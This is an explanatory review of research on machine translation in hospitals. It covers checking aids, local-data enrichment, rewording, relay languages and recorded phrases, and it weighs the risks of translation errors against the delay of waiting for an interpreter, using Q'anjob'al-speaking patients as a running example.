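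Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested two aids for judging translations with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, each with Google's Chinese translation, and decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They decided first without help and then with one of the aids. Of the 65, 35 saw Google's back-translation and 30 saw a label rating the translation as keeping all, most or only some of the meaning. The label came from a version of COMET that estimates quality without a professional translation for comparison. Three bilingual physicians had already judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do.

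The researchers scored each physician on accuracy and confidence together. A right decision counts as +c/5 and a wrong one as −c/5, where c is the physician's confidence in the decision from 1 to 5, and the score is the average over all sentences. A physician who was always right and fully confident would presumably score 100 on the paper's scale. The quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation left it almost unchanged, at 8.6 compared with 7.9.

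The results were very different for the three most dangerous translations:

| English sentence | Risk of the Chinese version | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three seizure medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |

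The software had labelled both high-risk translations as keeping most of the meaning. It gave its best label to two of the nine translations that the bilingual physicians rated as moderately risky or worse. Back-translation helped physicians judge the dangerous sentences, but physicians who saw labels were better at judging the adequate ones. A physician who wrongly rejects a good translation may send the patient home with a page in English. The better aid therefore depends on the harm a mistake would cause, and for a list of seizure medicines it is back-translation.

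The physicians had little confidence in using either aid in clinical work, rating it 2.6 out of 5 for the quality labels and 1.6 for Google's translations. The study covered one language, chose sentences likely to go wrong, and told the physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient. Back-translation may also work less well for ordinary errors than for these three. In *Simple Patient Care Instructions Translate Best* (2018), ratings of Spanish machine translations accounted for only about a third of the variation in the ratings of their back-translations.

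*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four aids for judging translations, using 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Participants saw 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance, half of them made unsafe by planted errors, and decided which they could safely give to a neighbour. One aid, a question table, shows answers drawn from the English original beside answers drawn from the back-translation so that readers can spot mismatches.

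| Aid | Right decisions | Changed a right decision to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Written explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlights on suspect words | 64.7% | 10.0% |

Even with the best aid, participants got nearly one decision in four wrong, compared with one in two expected from guessing. They were generally better at recognising good translations than bad ones, although catching bad ones matters more for safety. The highlights were the least effective aid, probably because they marked Spanish words that participants could not read. The physicians in the Chinese experiment had asked for a similar aid that explained where the errors were.

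All of these aids can only stop a bad translation from being used. After a clinician rejects a translation, someone who knows the language still has to write a better one.

### Adding local data

A hospital can also try to improve the translation model by training it further on documents that professionals have already translated, so that it is more likely to use the hospital's own terms and phrasing. When Seattle Children's did this, only the Vietnamese output improved. Martos and colleagues report that the main differences were in formatting and formality, and that the further-trained model used more complex language. Such language may suit professional translators better than parents.

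The evidence that enrichment made the Vietnamese translations safer is weak. Staff compared the enriched and unenriched versions on only two instructions per language, too few to show a change in dangerous errors. The main test did not include the unenriched Vietnamese model, and the enriched one still made clinically significant errors in 41 percent of sections.

Enrichment is difficult because a hospital has the most translated documents in the languages where they are least needed. Seattle had about nine times as many in Spanish as in Chinese, and it could not enrich the model for Somali, where enrichment could have helped most. Large language models offer a simpler route, since a user can put sample translations in the prompt. The researchers who translated medical questions into Tetun gave Gemini only ten samples and got a good result, but nobody has measured how much the samples contributed.

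### Rewording the English

Simpler English can prevent some errors. The review *Language Translation Apps in Health Care Settings* describes a small test in which Google Translate was about 70 percent accurate between English and Mandarin, and more accurate with short phrases free of technical terms.

In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording also helps where the translation model is weak. They used Google Translate on 500 sentences each in Amharic and Tigrinya, half from World Health Organization pages and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. They chose sentences to produce a wide range of errors, so the error rates don't reflect normal use. In Amharic, a phrase about weaning down a medication became an instruction to the patient to "cut off breasts". In Tigrinya, the software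 consistently translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide".

A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, then reworded the English before translation. This cleared up some ambiguities. Google had translated "5 pounds" as "5 kilograms", for example, and the reworded version correctly gave 2.27 kilograms. But the model also invented details, changing "stump" to "remaining part of your hand" although the text did not say which limb the patient had lost. Among the Amharic sentences written for individual patients, the share with high-risk errors fell by only 3.6 percentage points. Rewording cannot supply a medical term that the translation model lacks, and the Tigrinya translation still contained "insecticide".

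### Going through a middle language

Nigatu and colleagues also tried a machine version of relay interpreting. Google translated the English into Arabic, which it handles well and which is related to Amharic and Tigrinya, and then translated the Arabic into one of those two languages. The Arabic step sometimes resolved an ambiguity. The direct translation had described a "progressing" disease as improving, and going through Arabic corrected this. High-risk errors in the Tigrinya patient sentences fell by 6.8 points, but missing medical terms were still missing, and some drug names and other terms were more garbled than before. The researchers conclude that neither method works when the underlying model is poor.

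An important difference with human relay is that an interpreter who has no word for something can ask what it means and explain it. No study seems to have measured how much meaning is lost in relay or how often interpreters stop to repair a misunderstanding. The extra time is easier to estimate. In ordinary interpreting, listeners hear each statement twice, once in each language. In relay through Spanish they hear it three times, so a conversation takes about 50% longer, not counting time for clarifying questions.

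A hospital could also use software to interpret between English and Spanish and a person to interpret between Spanish and Q'anjob'al. The software would then handle the language pair it translates best, and the person would not need to know English. This arrangement has not been tested either. The software would have to understand Spanish spoken by someone who grew up speaking a Mayan language, and the person would have to know medical vocabulary and be ready to question the software's translations.

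### Limits by language and by risk

Brewster and colleagues suggest that unreviewed translation may be acceptable for low-risk, non-clinical tasks such as scheduling, but only in languages that meet strict standards. The results from Amharic and Tigrinya also support limiting unreviewed translation by type of text. Google's translations had the wrong meaning for 46.6 percent of the sentences written for individual patients and 38.5 percent of those with general health information. Among the faulty Amharic translations, 7.75 percent of the patient sentences had a life-threatening error, while only one general sentence did.

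In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes that hospitals decide before testing what a tool is for and which failures would rule it out. In his invented example, an AI system that follows up with Somali-speaking patients after surgery performs well on average but misses a warning sign. That miss could keep the system out of use despite its good average. He says the proposal is untested.

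A hospital could start with the test Jue describes at Harborview, where translators put machine output back into English without seeing the original. The test is cheap, and if the translators find made-up words in the output, the hospital can rule out machine translation for that language without further testing.

Limiting machine translation by risk is harder for speech than for documents. A clerk can read a letter before deciding whether it is low-risk, but a phone call to move an appointment may become high-risk halfway through, for example if the patient mentions that her chest has hurt since the morning. Clinics that use a tool approved for scheduling therefore need a way to bring in an interpreter during the call, and staff who can recognise from the machine's translation that one is needed.

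### Asking for the language and the town

Limiting machine translation to certain languages protects a patient only if the hospital knows which language she speaks. A patient who speaks little Spanish may still say yes when a clerk asks "Do you speak Spanish?" Asking which language she spoke at home as a child, and which town her family comes from, is more likely to identify a Mayan speaker, even if the clerk has to ask in Spanish. In Huehuetenango, the town is a strong clue to the language. A patient from Santa Eulalia probably speaks Q'anjob'al, one from San Miguel Acatán probably speaks Akateko, and one from Jacaltenango probably speaks Popti'.

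Knowing the patient's home town also helps an agency choose an interpreter who speaks the right variety, which matters especially for Mam and Mixteco. The patient and the interpreter can then talk for a minute about something ordinary and each say whether they understand the other. No study appears to have measured how many wrong bookings these questions prevent, but they are quick enough to be worth asking anyway. Some patients may hesitate to tell a hospital where they come from, so staff should explain why they are asking.

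### Phrases translated in advance

Software can also play sentences that people have translated beforehand. The Geneva University Hospitals and the University of Geneva developed BabelDr, which stores about 25,000 such sentences. A doctor speaks freely, and the program finds the nearest sentence on its list. If she asks "Is your temperature high?", the program shows her "Do you have fever?" and plays the translation only after she approves the sentence. Patients answer with a nod, a shake of the head or a gesture. Because the program only plays stored translations, it cannot invent one, but it can still play the wrong sentence if the doctor approves it by mistake.

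*A Speech-Enabled Fixed-Phrase Translator for Emergency Settings* (Spechbach, Gerlach and colleagues, 2019) reports a December 2017 test in which 12 French-speaking doctors used the translator to examine two university students acting as Arabic-speaking patients, one with a kidney stone and one with a bladder infection. The doctors reached the correct diagnosis in all 24 sessions, typically in 14 to 17 minutes, though half felt constrained by the tool. The test was easier than practice because both conditions are common and the doctors knew beforehand that the complaint was lower back pain. The actors also gave a negative or vague answer about any symptom outside their script, whereas a real patient might have a second problem and be unable to raise it.

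In *Evaluating the Usefulness of Translation Technologies for Emergency Response Communication* (2019), Turner, Choi and colleagues staged emergencies with 17 ambulance and fire crew members and 26 Spanish or Mandarin speakers with limited English. The crews used QuickSpeak, which plays recorded yes-or-no questions, and Google Translate, which was then an older and weaker system. Of the 26, 23 said QuickSpeak had helped them understand the crew, and seven said the same of Google Translate. Nobody checked what they had understood, and more than half of those who rated their English called it intermediate or better. The researchers found both tools less than satisfactory.

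Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi propose combining human-translated phrases for medical content with machine translation for the rest. This would suit a ward where most questions are routine. Staff and patients would need to see which kind of translation they were getting, because otherwise they could trust an unreliable translation of an answer just because the recorded question was reliable.

### What is left for Q'anjob'al

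Reviewing a machine translation into Q'anjob'al requires someone who reads and writes the language well and knows medical vocabulary, and such a person is at least as hard to find as an interpreter. A machine draft would save that person little or no time. Correcting ChatGPT's Armenian translations took nearly as long as translating from scratch, and its Q'anjob'al drafts would almost certainly be worse. The same person could help more by going through the discharge letter aloud with the patient and recording it on the patient's phone, since many Q'anjob'al speakers do not read the language.

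Back-translation and question tables fail because they need a model that can read Q'anjob'al. Quality labels need a model trained to judge Q'anjob'al translations. Enrichment needs hospital documents translated into Q'anjob'al, which few hospitals are likely to have. Limiting the software by language works well because staff only need to be told not to use it for Q'anjob'al.

Asking patients about their language and town, relay interpreting and recorded phrases all work for Q'anjob'al as they do for any language. Recordings make unusually good use of a scarce speaker's time. If each phrase took ten minutes to translate, check with a second speaker and record, a set of 100 would take about 17 hours and could serve every later patient in any hospital that shared it, whereas an hour spent correcting one letter helps one family. But recordings only let staff ask questions, which the patient can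 answer by nodding or pointing. For anything more, the hospital still has to find an interpreter, usually through relay.

### Whether a flawed machine beats no interpreter

People usually defend using software without these safeguards by arguing that a flawed machine is better than no interpreter. Feinberg and colleagues found that Google's voice app made far more errors than trained interpreters, but that comparison is irrelevant if no interpreter is available. The argument depends on several claims, each of which can be false in a particular case.

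The argument that machine translation is better than nothing assumes that no interpreter is available. For common languages, a hospital can often reach a phone interpreter within a few minutes, and for less common ones perhaps within an hour. The argument is stronger for documents. Martos and colleagues write that urgent professional translations can arrive in 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases but more often take several days. Sometimes the hospital caused the shortage by never signing a contract that covers the language.

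The patient must also be unable to wait, like someone struggling to breathe rather than someone who needs a diet sheet. Many visits involve both urgent and non-urgent needs, so staff can treat pain immediately and explain a new medicine once an interpreter is on the line.

When no interpreter is available, using machine translation is justified only if it conveys enough to be useful. That is plausible for Spanish and doubtful for Somali. There is no evidence that it conveys anything in Q'anjob'al, so even being unable to find an interpreter at any hour does not justify using it for that language.

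Someone also has to notice translation errors, which is unlikely when the output is fluent. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington short Spanish messages with English translations and asked them to choose the matching picture. One message said that the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation began with "Write letters". Visitors who knew no Spanish failed to notice any type of error, even clumsy English. They often relied on a translation because they had no way to check it and nothing else to go on, not because they believed it. Patients are in the same position, but they may not get the feedback the visitors did. The visitors learned after each choice whether it was right, and experiencing the errors led them to reconsider using the tool, whereas a patient who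 takes the wrong dose may never find out why he felt ill.

Better models may make this worse for a time. Carpuat and colleagues cite research showing that clumsy wording lowers people's trust more than wrong meaning does, so people will trust a tool too much if it becomes fluent before it becomes accurate.

Finally, hospitals need to ensure that using translation software as a stopgap doesn't make interpreters scarcer later. Lopez Vera leaves open whether AI can be better than no interpreting, but warns that routinely using it in place of interpreters would normalise a lower standard of care for these patients. When staff can get by with an app, they stop making the complaints that might have led the hospital to hire an interpreter. Hospitals can reduce this risk by logging each use of the app as an unmet request for an interpreter, and by still calling an interpreter afterwards.

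The remaining question is whether waiting would do more harm than a mistake. Let p be the chance of a serious error, u the chance that nobody notices it, H the harm it would then do, and D the harm of waiting for an interpreter. Using the software makes sense when

p × u × H < D

Suppose an ambulance crew reaches an Arabic speaker with a swollen face who can hardly breathe. D is very large. The crew needs to know a few things, such as whether he has eaten nuts or taken a new medicine. Short yes-or-no questions keep p low, and recorded questions would lower it further. The crew can reduce u by asking him to point to where it hurts, because a wrong translation would produce an odd gesture. They can also include a question to which the answer should be no, since a patient who says yes to it is probably saying yes to everything.

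An hour later the same man is stable, and a doctor wants to explain when to use an adrenaline injector. D is now only the wait for a phone interpreter, and a translation mistake could kill him the next time he eats a nut.
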